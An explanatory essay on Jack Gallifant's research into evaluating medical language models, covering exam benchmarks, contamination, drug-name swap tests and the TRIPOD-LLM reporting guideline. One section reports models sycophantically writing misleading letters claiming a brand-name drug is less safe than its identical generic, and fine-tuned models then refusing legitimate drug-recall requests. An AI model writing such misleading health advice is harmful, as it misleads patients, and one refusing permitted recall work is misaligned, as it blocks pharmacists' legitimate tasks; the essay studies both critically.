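# Jack Gallifant on trustworthy evaluation of clinical language models

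## Gallifant's work and his case against exam scores as proof of readiness

Jack Gallifant is a physician and researcher who studies how people test large language models (LLMs) for medical use. Developers train LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then usually tune them to answer questions and follow instructions. LLMs have been passing medical licensing exams since 2023. In his papers, nearly all of them co-written, Gallifant argues that even a very high exam score is weak evidence that a model is ready for use with patients.

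### Career and papers

Gallifant worked as a physician in the UK and helped to develop digital tools for the National Health Service, according to *Jack Gallifant*, a staff profile from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. His earlier papers on language models list him at the critical care department of Guy's & St Thomas', a London hospital trust, and at the Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a group best known for its open database of intensive care records. By October 2024 his papers listed him at Harvard and Mass General Brigham. The undated profile describes him as a postdoctoral research fellow in the AI in Medicine program there, though his post may have changed since.

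In medicine, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Gallifant is the first author of two documents about disclosure. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024) assesses the report OpenAI published when it launched GPT-4. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is a checklist of what studies of LLMs must report.

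He shares first authorship with Shan Chen, a colleague in Boston, on two more papers. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic drug names in exam questions and found that models' scores fell. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared the links between diseases and demographic groups in pretraining data (the large body of text a model first learns from) with real disease rates in the United States. They also examined how bias in that text affects what models write.

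Gallifant was last and corresponding author of *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which assembled 568 exam questions with medical images from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, each in its original language and in English.

Gallifant had a smaller part in other papers. He is third of ten authors on *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), a study of web text, and eighth of nine on *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which is about models that go along with false claims. He is also credited on a 2025 editorial in the journal *NEJM AI*. ML Anthology's *Gallifant, Jack*, a list of machine-learning conference papers, adds a multilingual benchmark for ophthalmology and a framework for describing what a model knows. Many of these papers share co-authors, especially the radiation oncologist Danielle Bitterman, Leo Anthony Celi of MIT,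 and Chen, and the case against exam scores is as much that group's as Gallifant's.

### How a model sits a medical exam

The scores in dispute come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Medical benchmarks usually take their questions from real exams. MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues released in 2020, contains questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Researchers mostly use its roughly 12,700 English questions, many of which describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. MedMCQA, which Ankit Pal and colleagues released in 2022, contains more than 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. These questions tend to be shorter than MedQA's and more often ask for a plain fact.

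To score a model, a tester gives it the question with its lettered options, reads off the letter in the reply and compares it with the key:

accuracy = (answers that match the key) / (all questions)

The score counts only correct answers, and blind guessing among four options yields about 25%. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound deduction, a dangerous wrong answer is penalized no more than a harmless one, and a model that declines to answer loses the mark. Matos and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models refused to answer some questions when the testers withheld the picture, which lowered their scores.

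Here is an invented exam question. A 71-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. A week after she starts an antibiotic for a bladder infection, she has large bruises, and a blood test shows that her blood clots far too slowly. Which antibiotic is the most likely cause: (A) fosfomycin, (B) nitrofurantoin, (C) trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole or (D) cephalexin? The correct answer is C, because that drug slows the breakdown of warfarin.

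Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. It would occur if a developer copied a revision website containing this question and its key into the pretraining data. The model might still work out the answer, whereas memorization means that it answers from stored text. A tester can look for memorization by moving trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole from C to A. If the model still answers C, it is probably repeating the memorized key.

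In a different setting, Hansen and colleagues found that the contents of training data do not determine what a model does with them. They counted how often disease names appear near words for race and gender in RedPajama, a public collection of web text that probably overlaps heavily with the undisclosed training data of commercial models. Words for Hispanic people rarely appeared near tuberculosis, yet GPT-4 produced too many Hispanic patients when asked to write tuberculosis cases. Other pairs, such as Black patients and hypertension, were slightly overrepresented in the text but heavily overrepresented in GPT-4's output.

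A robust model answers equally well when a question's wording changes but its medical content doesn't, such as when "warfarin" is replaced with "Coumadin", a brand name for the same drug. A model can fail this test without contamination, for instance because the brand name was rarer in its training text.

Clinical readiness requires much broader evidence that a model performs safely and usefully at a stated clinical task, with its real users and in its real setting. The woman herself might type only that bruises have appeared on her legs and ask whether to worry, leaving out the warfarin because she has taken it for years. Without four options to choose from, the model has to ask what she takes, recognise the danger and send her for help. It also has to do this reliably for other people who leave out other things. Picking C on the exam version is only weak evidence that it could.

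### The argument, premise by premise

Four premises carry the argument that runs through these papers:

1. Clinical use needs reliable performance on real tasks.
2. Exams supply the options and fix the wording.
3. Earlier exposure to the items can raise a score.
4. A score can move when the medicine has not changed.

It follows that a high score is not sufficient evidence of readiness.

Clinical use requires reliable performance on real tasks, but it is hard to connect an exam to any such task. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a range of simulated exams. Gallifant and colleagues replied that it was unclear which downstream task (the job a model does once in use) a multiple-choice exam represents, beyond perhaps exposing faults in the exams themselves. They noted that people often use LLMs to get short written answers, which a multiple-choice test does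 not measure. Their objection is that no one has shown a link between exam scores and real tasks, which leaves open whether one exists. A developer could answer it by naming the task and showing that exam scores predict performance on it.

WorldMedQA-V shows how much clinical complexity an exam format leaves out. Matos and colleagues started with 726 questions and kept 568, dropping those with several images or more than one correct answer. They acknowledge that real cases often allow several valid diagnoses or treatments. They also ran the test without the images, and the accuracy of OpenAI's two GPT-4o models typically changed by only 1 to 3%. The written question and its options were evidently enough for most items, so a good score on this exam is poor evidence that those two models could read a scan.

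Gallifant and colleagues found benchmark test items in widely used pretraining collections. Outsiders usually cannot check for this in commercial models, because the developers keep the training data secret. One remedy is to write or collect new questions, and WorldMedQA-V presents its questions as previously unseen. I would not rely heavily on that description, because the Japanese health ministry, for example, publishes its exam questions with the answers.

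Scores also change when the medical content stays the same. The drug-name swaps lowered models' scores by between 1 and 10%. Translation can also change scores. GPT-4o failed the Israeli questions in Hebrew with 58% but passed the same questions in English with 63%, while on the Brazilian questions it did better in Portuguese (75%) than in English (67%). These gaps deserve some caution, because the 568 questions are spread over four countries, an average of 142 each, so a five-point gap is only about seven questions.

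Another team made a harsher edit, replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". All six models lost accuracy, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini dropped by around 9 to 16%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by over 33%. Part of that loss may be because ruling out every listed answer is harder than recognising the right one. Newer models have overtaken all of those in these experiments, so the figures show that a fragile model can score highly, but they don't measure how fragile current models are.

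Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why "not sufficient" is the right strength for the conclusion:

odds of readiness after the score = odds before × P(high score | ready) / P(high score | not ready)

A model that is ready for clinical use will nearly always score high on an exam. An unready model can also score high because it has seen the questions before, the answer options help it, or the wording is familiar. The more often this happens, the weaker a high score is as evidence of readiness, and if unready models scored high as often as ready ones, it would be no evidence at all. If, for illustration, 95% of ready models and 80% of unready ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is ready by about 1.2, and a fail divides them by 4. An exam can therefore still be useful for ruling models out.

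The conclusion concerns the evidence rather than the models' ability, and a model with a contaminated score may still be an excellent diagnostician. In April 2026 a team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Science* that an LLM outperformed physicians on many tasks, including emergency room decisions and choosing next steps in treatment. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) quotes Arjun Manrai, one of the study's senior authors, as saying that the model "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines". The article presents the results as a reason to run prospective clinical trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. One can accept the team's findings about ability and still want such trials before a model is deployed.

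### Doctors sit exams too

Requiring more than an exam score from clinical software does not hold it to a higher standard than doctors, because no country licenses doctors by exam alone. Medical students spend years on wards under supervision, and new graduates in the UK work for a year with provisional registration before getting full registration. Senior colleagues watch how they take a history, cope with doubt and ask for help. The equivalent for a model would be supervised testing on the task it is meant to do.

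An exam score may also predict different things for a person and for a model. A student who can answer the warfarin question has almost always learned to question a patient as well, because the same training teaches both, so examiners can test one skill and infer the rest. Models have not been trained that way, so the same inference needs separate evidence. Chen and colleagues give one reason to doubt it. Models that could match brand and generic drug names almost perfectly still complied when asked to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under another name, which few students who knew the names were equivalent would do.

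Some evidence suggests that exam scores do predict useful behaviour in models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a *Nature Medicine* study that compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two specialised tools for clinicians. The general models did better on both US licensing questions and open-ended medical conversations, so the exam scores correctly predicted which group would do better in conversation. They were less reliable within the leading group. Gemini came top of the exam with 97.4% but scored 79.3% in the conversations, behind GPT at 88.0%. The tests use different scales, so the drop in Gemini's score means little by itself, but the change in ranking means that a hospital choosing between Gemini and GPT by exam score would have picked the weaker one for talking to patients.

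## Drug-name tests of contamination, memorization and robustness

Most drugs have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, which identifies the active ingredient, and one or more brand names, such as Advil. Exam questions mostly use generic names while patients often use brand names, so a model's good exam score may depend on wording that patients often don't use. In 2024, Gallifant, Chen and eight co-authors published RABBITS (Robust Assessment of Biomedical Benchmarks Involving drug Term Substitutions for Language Models), a test that checks for this by swapping drug names.

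### How RABBITS works

Gallifant and colleagues extracted 2,271 generic drug names linked to 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of drug names. Swapping these names automatically would have produced nonsense, because some brand names are ordinary words ("today", "perform"), some belong to veterinary products, and some belong to creams, which make no sense in a question about an intravenous drug. Replacing only the first half of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with a brand name gives a name that nobody uses. Insulin and caffeine were also unsuitable, because insulin is also a hormone and caffeine is in coffee. The team removed such cases in several rounds, partly with GPT-4o's help, and Gallifant then picked one brand name for each remaining generic, which left 525 pairs.

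They swapped names in both the questions and the answer options. After dropping questions with no drug to swap and questions that the swap had made ambiguous, they had 378 of 1,271 from MedQA and 348 of 4,180 from MedMCQA. The exams used generic names so heavily that there were 1,442 swaps from generic to brand and only 29 from brand to generic, and the team reported results only for the former. Each model answered both versions:

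change = accuracy with brand names − accuracy with generic names

A model that treats the two names as interchangeable should score about zero. The team kept the altered questions private so they wouldn't end up in training data.

### What the models lost

Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average across 23 models. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%.

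Those percentages give the two exams equal weight and don't show the large difference between them. With brand names instead of generic names, Llama-3-70B's correct answers fell from 272 to 232 of 348 on MedMCQA, but only from 284 to 275 of 378 on MedQA. The MedMCQA loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. The MedQA loss could be, because some answers may also have changed from wrong to right, and the preprint gives only the totals. If more than about 21 MedQA answers changed in total, counting both directions, a net loss of 9 is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

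A few of the scores in the revised preprint look odd. GPT-3.5 has an accuracy of 97.3% with generic names, ahead of GPT-4 at 92.0% and GPT-4o at 90.4%, although it was an older model that trailed GPT-4 badly on other medical tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash likewise beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost ten points. An error in running or scoring some of the commercial models seems likelier than GPT-3.5 really outperforming its successors, so its drop of only 0.4 points is poor evidence of robustness. The open models' scores look more plausible. The abstract of the version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, still called the drop of 1–10% "consistent", but in the preprint's table two of the 23 models improved and some MedMCQA losses exceeded 12 points.

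Some models that developers had tuned further for medicine lost more. One tuned variant of Llama-3-8B scored 0.85 with generic names, near the top of a public medical leaderboard, but 0.70 with brand names. Its untuned parent fell from 0.60 to 0.53. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that such drops could help expose overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted to the benchmark more than to the subject. With brand names, the tuned model still led its parent by 17 points, about two-thirds of its 25-point lead with generic names.

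### Memorization or unfamiliar names?

Gallifant and his coauthors conclude that the models' exam performance "may be driven by memorization and not reasoning ability". As evidence, they cite a search for the exam questions in Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They split each question into runs of eight tokens and looked for exact matches. By this measure, 99% of MedQA test questions and 34% of MedMCQA questions were contaminated.

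The measure probably overstates exposure, especially for MedQA. "Which of the following is the most likely" is already eight words long, and exam writers use it very often. The preprint doesn't specify how many matches make a question count as contaminated. If one is enough, nearly every long question with a stock ending will count, even if Dolma contains neither the rest of the question nor the answer.

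Replacing drug names hurt models more on MedMCQA than on MedQA, even though MedQA has far more overlap. If models stumble when the wording departs from what they memorized, MedQA should have shown the larger drop. The authors think the difference in contamination likely explains the result. They don't spell out the mechanism, but presumably a long memorized question leaves enough familiar text around the new drug name to trigger the stored answer. They also tested OLMo-1.7-7B, which was trained only on Dolma. It lost nothing on MedQA and about 3 points on MedMCQA.

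That check is weak because OLMo scored 31% on MedQA both times. This is only six points above blind guessing, so the score had little room to fall, and the model evidently hadn't memorized many answers despite the overlap. The reasoning also has a gap, because if a fall is a sign of memorization and a steady score is a sign of even more, no result of the swap could be evidence against memorization.

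Question style may explain the difference more simply. A model can often infer what a drug is for from the symptoms and history in MedQA's long patient descriptions. A short MedMCQA question may offer no other clues if the model doesn't recognize the drug's name.

The main alternative explanation to memorization is that brand names are rare in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times, a ratio of almost 200 to 1. In the Pile, another open collection, the medians are 28,074 and 19. A model trained on thousands of mentions of ibuprofen but only a handful of mentions of one of its brands may reason worse about the brand, even if it has memorized no exam questions. These counts come from the long list of brand names rather than the 525 that Gallifant chose. Those 525 may well be more common, so the ratio for the test could be smaller.

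Even though the names are rare, the larger models scored over 97% on multiple-choice questions that only required matching brands to generics. A model that misses 3% of names would miss at least one in about 5% of the MedMCQA questions, which contain about 1.8 swaps each. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell by more than twice that. But matching a name to one of several options is easier than recalling it in the middle of a clinical problem, and this could account for much of the remaining loss.

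Testing models on new questions could help distinguish between the two explanations. If a model still did worse with brand names on questions that had never been public, memorized exam questions could not be the cause. RABBITS uses only existing questions, so it shows that models do worse with brand names but doesn't establish why.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* gives better evidence that contamination can raise a medical exam score. It tested models on questions from public datasets and then on 200 questions that showed no sign of contamination. Accuracy fell notably for a few models, including MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which had the highest contamination. Reasoning scores, which were based on new explanations by medical experts, hardly changed for any model. If the 200 questions had simply been harder, accuracy should have fallen more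 evenly across the models.

### Does fragility grow with size?

Gallifant and colleagues also write that the effect grows with model size, but their own scores are mixed. If the effect did grow, larger models would be more accurate on exams and also more dependent on the exams' wording. The table below compares a small and a large model from each of four families. It also gives each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, because a model near 25% is mostly guessing and can't fall much further. I calculated these shares from the preprint's figures as (original − swapped) / (original − 25).

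| Family | Small model: points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy | Large model: points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 70B) | 1.6 | 15% | 4.4 | 15% |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 6.1 | 17% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Qwen2 (7B, 72B) | 6.8 | 19% | 3.8 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B | 6.6 | 22% | 6.3 | 14% |

The larger model lost more raw points in two families and fewer in the other two. As a share of above-chance accuracy, it lost less in three families and about the same in the fourth. Most of the support for the claim comes from very small models, such as Microsoft's phi-1, which scored 23% and so had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

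### Knowing a fact without using it

A model may fail a swapped question because it doesn't recognise the brand name, or because it recognises the name but doesn't apply what it knows. Chen and colleagues showed in their 2025 study of sycophancy that the second failure occurs. Sycophancy here means going along with a request even though the model knows enough to see that it is wrong.

The researchers chose 50 drugs from RABBITS, ranging from very common to rare in training text. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter warning people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic instead. All five models could recognize the two as the same drug, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama-3-8B complied 47 times, and Llama-3-70B refused 21 times.

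Small changes to the prompt helped a great deal. When told that they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models barely changed. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the brand and generic names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama-3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. Llama-3-8B mostly refused without explaining what was wrong. These gains show that the models had the knowledge but that the original request hadn't prompted them to use it. Adding such a hint is less useful as a remedy, because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact the model will need.

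The team then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples of such requests with good refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini went from 12 refusals to 100, of which 79 gave the correct reason. Llama-3-8B went from 30 to 99. The improvement carried over to other pairs of equivalent names, such as writers and their pseudonyms. After fine-tuning, though, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama-3-8B with only 12. Half of those requests were about real drug safety recalls. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance and point out that the models explained their refusals, but such refusals could hinder a pharmacist trying to send out a recall notice.

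The fine-tuning hardly changed scores on ten general and medical benchmarks, including all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. The same model could therefore get nearly the same exam score whether it complied with most false requests or refused all of them.

The letters are an imperfect test of reasoning. A brand-name drug and its generic share an active ingredient but can differ in their other ingredients, and manufacturers sometimes recall a bad batch, so a warning about one version isn't always absurd. A request for a persuasive letter also encourages a model to write what the user wants rather than what is true. Still, the results show that a model's drug knowledge can fail to affect its answer when no memorized exam question is involved. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are not a guide to the models that patients use now.

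### Clues inside drug names

Another advantage of generic names over brand names is that many reveal what the drug does. Names ending in "-cillin" belong to penicillin antibiotics and names ending in "-olol" to beta blockers. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far models rely on such endings. They attached real endings to meaningless stems to make names for fictitious drugs, such as "dimicillin", and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models tended to treat these as real members of the drug class, much more than they did wholly invented words such as "dimiglimto". In the multiple-choice version, where "non-existent drug" was an option, the larger models showed this tendency more strongly.

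For real drugs, the researchers estimated how much of a model's response depended on the ending alone:

affix score = [P(real ending only) − P(all invented)] / [P(real name) − P(all invented)]

P is the probability the model assigns to the correct definition of the drug's class. As an invented example, suppose P is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin comes from "-cillin". The researchers averaged this score over ten invented variants of each name. They calculated similar scores for the stem and for the combination of stem and ending, and took the combination score as a sign of knowledge about the particular drug.

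They applied this to 653 drugs and three small open models. One was Olmo 3 7B, from the non-profit institute Ai2, which publishes its models' training data. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that answers about 12–18% of the drugs appeared to depend on the name's ending, and that Olmo showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for another 51–59%. The ranges cover two tasks, choosing a definition and answering a user's question about whether the drug treats a condition. Relying on the ending led Olmo to describe antazoline as if it were naphazoline, and to credit seliciclib with the clinical trials of other "-ciclib" cancer drugs.

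The larger percentage is easy to misread because it includes any drug whose real name gets much the same response from a model as gibberish does. This can happen because the model accepts any word as a drug name. On the second task, 474 drugs met this criterion for Meditron, a model tuned for medicine. It answered 91% of the questions about them correctly, but it also treated most nonsense words as real drugs.

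Because Olmo's training data are public, Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug appeared in them. Drug-specific knowledge was greater for drugs that appeared more often, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.19 on the two tasks (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). Ai2 reports that the rarer a drug was, the more the answers depended on the ending of its name. This correlation was −0.21 for the choice of definitions, but it was not statistically significant when users asked about treatment. These results support the view that rarity weakens a model's knowledge of a drug, though the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

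The study suggests another explanation for the losses in RABBITS. Replacing metoprolol with Lopressor removes the "-olol" that marks the drug as a beta blocker, so a model could do worse on the brand-name version without having memorized the question. If this is right, the losses should be concentrated among generics with informative endings, which the RABBITS team could check with their existing data.

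### OpenEvidence and the contaminated benchmarks

Contamination became part of a commercial dispute in 2026, after the *Nature Medicine* study in which general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Darwin Research reports that OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on MedQA and UpToDate 88.4%, just behind Claude's 90.2% and well behind Gemini. The makers of OpenEvidence attacked the study on LinkedIn. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that they argued the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. They also objected that HealthBench, the study's test of medical conversations, was created by OpenAI and rewarded style. In one example, their tool scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header.

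OpenEvidence's charge of contamination is plausible, although the company had an obvious interest in discrediting a test that its product had lost. EMARKETER also notes that frontier models train on public data that include medical exams. But proof that a model has seen a question doesn't establish how many marks it gained as a result. Claude was probably exposed to much the same public text as Gemini, yet it finished less than a point ahead of OpenEvidence, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead of almost eight points.

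The published peer reviews support part of the complaint. Reviewers had warned of an "unavoidable epistemic circularity" between how benchmarks are designed, how they are scored and how developers optimise their models. The researchers responded by adding a third test made for the study. This answers the charge of contamination better than any argument about MedQA, provided the test's questions weren't public when the models were trained.

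OpenEvidence had itself relied on exam scores. In summer 2025 it announced the first AI to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam, and Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine if the result had been bad.

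## Reporting standards and review by outsiders

The dispute over OpenEvidence was hard to settle partly because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data. Gallifant has worked on two responses to this kind of secrecy: TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist of what a study must disclose, and an outside review of OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

A reporting guideline deals only with whether a study discloses how it was done. Judging whether the study was done well is quality appraisal, and independent evaluation means testing or review by people who neither built the model nor profit from it. If a company tests its own model on ten easy questions and publishes the questions, the answers and the settings, its disclosure is complete, but the test is poor and nobody outside the company has tried the model.

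Researchers who review the medical literature often use separate tools to assess reporting and quality. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked the reporting of 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM, then judged their quality and risk of bias with an adapted QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests.

### What TRIPOD-LLM asks for

TRIPOD began in 2015 as a minimum reporting standard for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's outcome. A 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, covered machine learning. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended it again, because the earlier versions didn't cover things like prompts or the grading of free text.

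The checklist has 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems. Every study must address 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems. Whether the rest apply depends on the research design, such as building a new model or testing an existing one, and on the task, such as summarizing records or translating.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a commercial LLM can draft replies to messages patients send through its website. A team has the model draft replies to 200 past messages and asks two doctors whether each draft is safe to send. TRIPOD-LLM would class this as an evaluation of an existing model on long-form question answering.

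The team must describe the sources of the training, tuning and test data separately (item 5a), what those data contain (5b), and the dates of the oldest and newest text (5c). If the patients wrote their messages in 2026 and the model's training text ended in 2025, the messages can't be in that text. If the developer hasn't disclosed when the training text ended, the guideline allows the team to write that the information is unavailable.

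Under item 6a, researchers should report the model's name, version and last date of training. Without the version, another hospital might test a different model under the same name and be unable to tell why its results differ.

Items 9a and 9b cover how the team designed and chose its prompts, and what data it used to develop them. If the team tried twenty prompts on the same 200 messages and kept the one that scored best, the model would probably do worse on new messages, and readers would know to expect this only if the team reported how it chose the prompt.

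Under item 7b, researchers should explain how their chosen measure relates to the real task and, where applicable, how well it matches human judgment. Many automated measures give higher scores to text that overlaps more with a reference text. "Stop taking your warfarin tonight" and "Don't stop taking your warfarin tonight" overlap almost completely, so a draft with the wrong instruction could still score well.

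The doctors' qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed come under item 7d. Suppose each doctor labels 10 of the 200 drafts unsafe, but they pick only 2 of the same drafts. They still agree on 184 drafts, or 92%, because they both call most drafts safe. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

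Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two doctors largely disagree about which drafts are dangerous. The guideline doesn't specify a statistic, so the team could comply by reporting only the 92%.

Item 19d requires papers to state the intended input, the intended user and the level of human oversight. An error in a draft that a nurse reads before sending carries a different risk from the same error in a message sent automatically.

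### How the team made the list

Gallifant and Bitterman drafted the first candidate items from earlier TRIPOD guidelines and related literature, and colleagues helped expand the list to 64. The team then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each proposed item anonymously before the organizers seek agreement. They invited 56 people, and 26 responded. Twenty of these worked in AI, machine learning, clinical informatics or language processing, and 14 of the 23 who gave a location were in North America. The steering group and an expert panel settled the final list in online meetings on April 22 and 24, 2024. The survey closed on April 23, so it was still open during the first meeting.

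Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the expedited process may have limited the consensus and the range of opinion. They worked quickly because a slower process might have produced a list for models that nobody used any more. To keep the list current, they planned for an expert panel to meet every three months, with the power to change, merge, split or retire items. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, lists no later version of the guideline in its catalogue. But the entry dates from January 10, 2025, two days after the guideline was published, so it doesn't show whether the panel has kept to its schedule.

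### What a complete report can leave out

By its own description, the guideline "is not a quality appraisal tool" and doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. No item requires a check for contamination. The closest are item 5c, which covers dates, and an item in the separate checklist for abstracts, under which researchers report, where relevant, whether they held the test data out of training. No item requires a test with changed wording either. Two items cover the consistency of a model's output, but a team could address both without rewording any questions.

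A study could therefore complete the checklist while reporting a MedQA score of 90%, stating that the training data are unavailable, and never testing the model with swapped drug names. The paper itself cites RABBITS as evidence of the risks of LLMs.

A reasonable defense of this gap is that TRIPOD-LLM covers tasks from translation to forecasting deaths, and no single robustness test would suit all of them. But the checklist could require authors to disclose whether they ran a test without requiring them to run one. For evaluations in healthcare settings, it already tells authors to give the study's registration number or state that they didn't register it. A similar item could ask authors to describe any contamination check or state that they made none. This would make the omission visible and stay within the scope of a reporting guideline.

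### Adherence, uptake and overlap

The most detailed evidence on adherence comes from radiology. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 studies published between November 30, 2022 and the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version. Full prompts appeared in 41.1% of the studies, and 26.0% gave none. Only 22.8% reported how many times they ran each query. This matters because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

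Reporting didn't improve after Gallifant's team released TRIPOD-LLM as a preprint on July 25, 2024. The share of studies giving full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But authors had probably written many of the later papers before the preprint appeared, and the journal version didn't come out until January 2025, after the last study in the review. Suh and colleagues caution that the follow-up was too short to measure the guideline's effect.

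They also found that, of 109 studies that tested models on radiology cases, 71 used public datasets and none reworded the cases. Even with perfect reporting, those studies would not show whether a model had seen the cases before.

Experience with the original TRIPOD suggests that researchers don't always follow a reporting guideline after it is published. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* examined 53 studies of models that predicted outcomes for patients with COVID-19. Studies using conventional statistics met on average 38% of the requirements of TRIPOD, which had been available since 2015. Machine-learning studies met 28% of the requirements of TRIPOD+AI, but that comparison is harsher because TRIPOD+AI didn't exist until 2024.

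Some researchers have adopted TRIPOD-LLM. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, for example, attaches a completed checklist. Gallifant's team urged journals to enforce the guideline during peer review, but individual papers don't show how many journals do. Authors can also misunderstand what compliance means. The checklist can help with transparency but can't ensure rigor, yet *Artificial intelligence versus classical scoring systems*, a study of kidney stone surgery, says it followed TRIPOD-LLM "to ensure transparency and methodological rigor".

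Researchers also have many checklists to choose from. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* counted 27 reporting guidelines and checklists for AI in health research published from 2020 to 2025. The closest to TRIPOD-LLM is CHART, which the CHART Collaborative (2025) set out in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. CHART covers studies that put health questions to a chatbot and assess the answers, and it has 12 items and 39 subitems. Its Delphi survey was much larger than TRIPOD-LLM's, with 531 people completing both rounds, and other researchers tested the draft checklist on published studies. Gary Collins and Giovanni Cacciamani worked on both guidelines.

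The hospital's study of drafted replies could fall under both guidelines, which ask for different things:

| Does the checklist explicitly ask for this? | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| The study prompts themselves | No, only how authors developed them | Yes |
| All of the model's answers | No | Yes |
| Whether assessors knew which model they were grading | No | Yes |
| Dates of the oldest and newest training text | Yes | No |
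| How far the assessors agreed | Yes | No |
| Level of human oversight in use | Yes | No |
| A contamination check | No | No |
| A test with changed wording | No | No |

Following both would take a good deal of paperwork and give readers a fuller account of the hospital's study, but it still wouldn't prompt the team to run either test in the last two rows. The CHART Collaborative likewise presents its list as a reporting guideline and notes that no quality appraisal tool exists for such studies.

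*Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, a study that followed CHART, put questions about irritable bowel syndrome to five chatbots in July 2026. It states that it collected a single answer to each question and didn't assess whether the answers would stay the same on repetition. Readers can see this limitation, but they still don't know how much the chatbots' advice varies.

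### The outside review of GPT-4

OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them. No journal had reviewed the report, so Gallifant and colleagues reviewed it themselves. Twelve reviewers from six countries, with expertise ranging from AI to law and bioethics, commented on it separately. The team then grouped all the comments.

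Gallifant and his coauthors praised OpenAI for testing the model on many exams and in many languages, and for voluntarily writing a detailed system card. They also welcomed its use of outside experts to look for harmful behavior, but objected that most of them came from Western countries. The TRIPOD-LLM survey later had a similar imbalance.

The reviewers mainly complained that OpenAI had disclosed very little about the training data beyond saying that it used public and licensed material. They couldn't judge how well the data represented different patients or what biases the model might have absorbed. OpenAI also said too little about the people whose ratings it used to tune the model's answers. The reviewers pointed out that Google's Med-PaLM and the University of Florida's GatorTron, both built for medicine, came with much more detail about their data.

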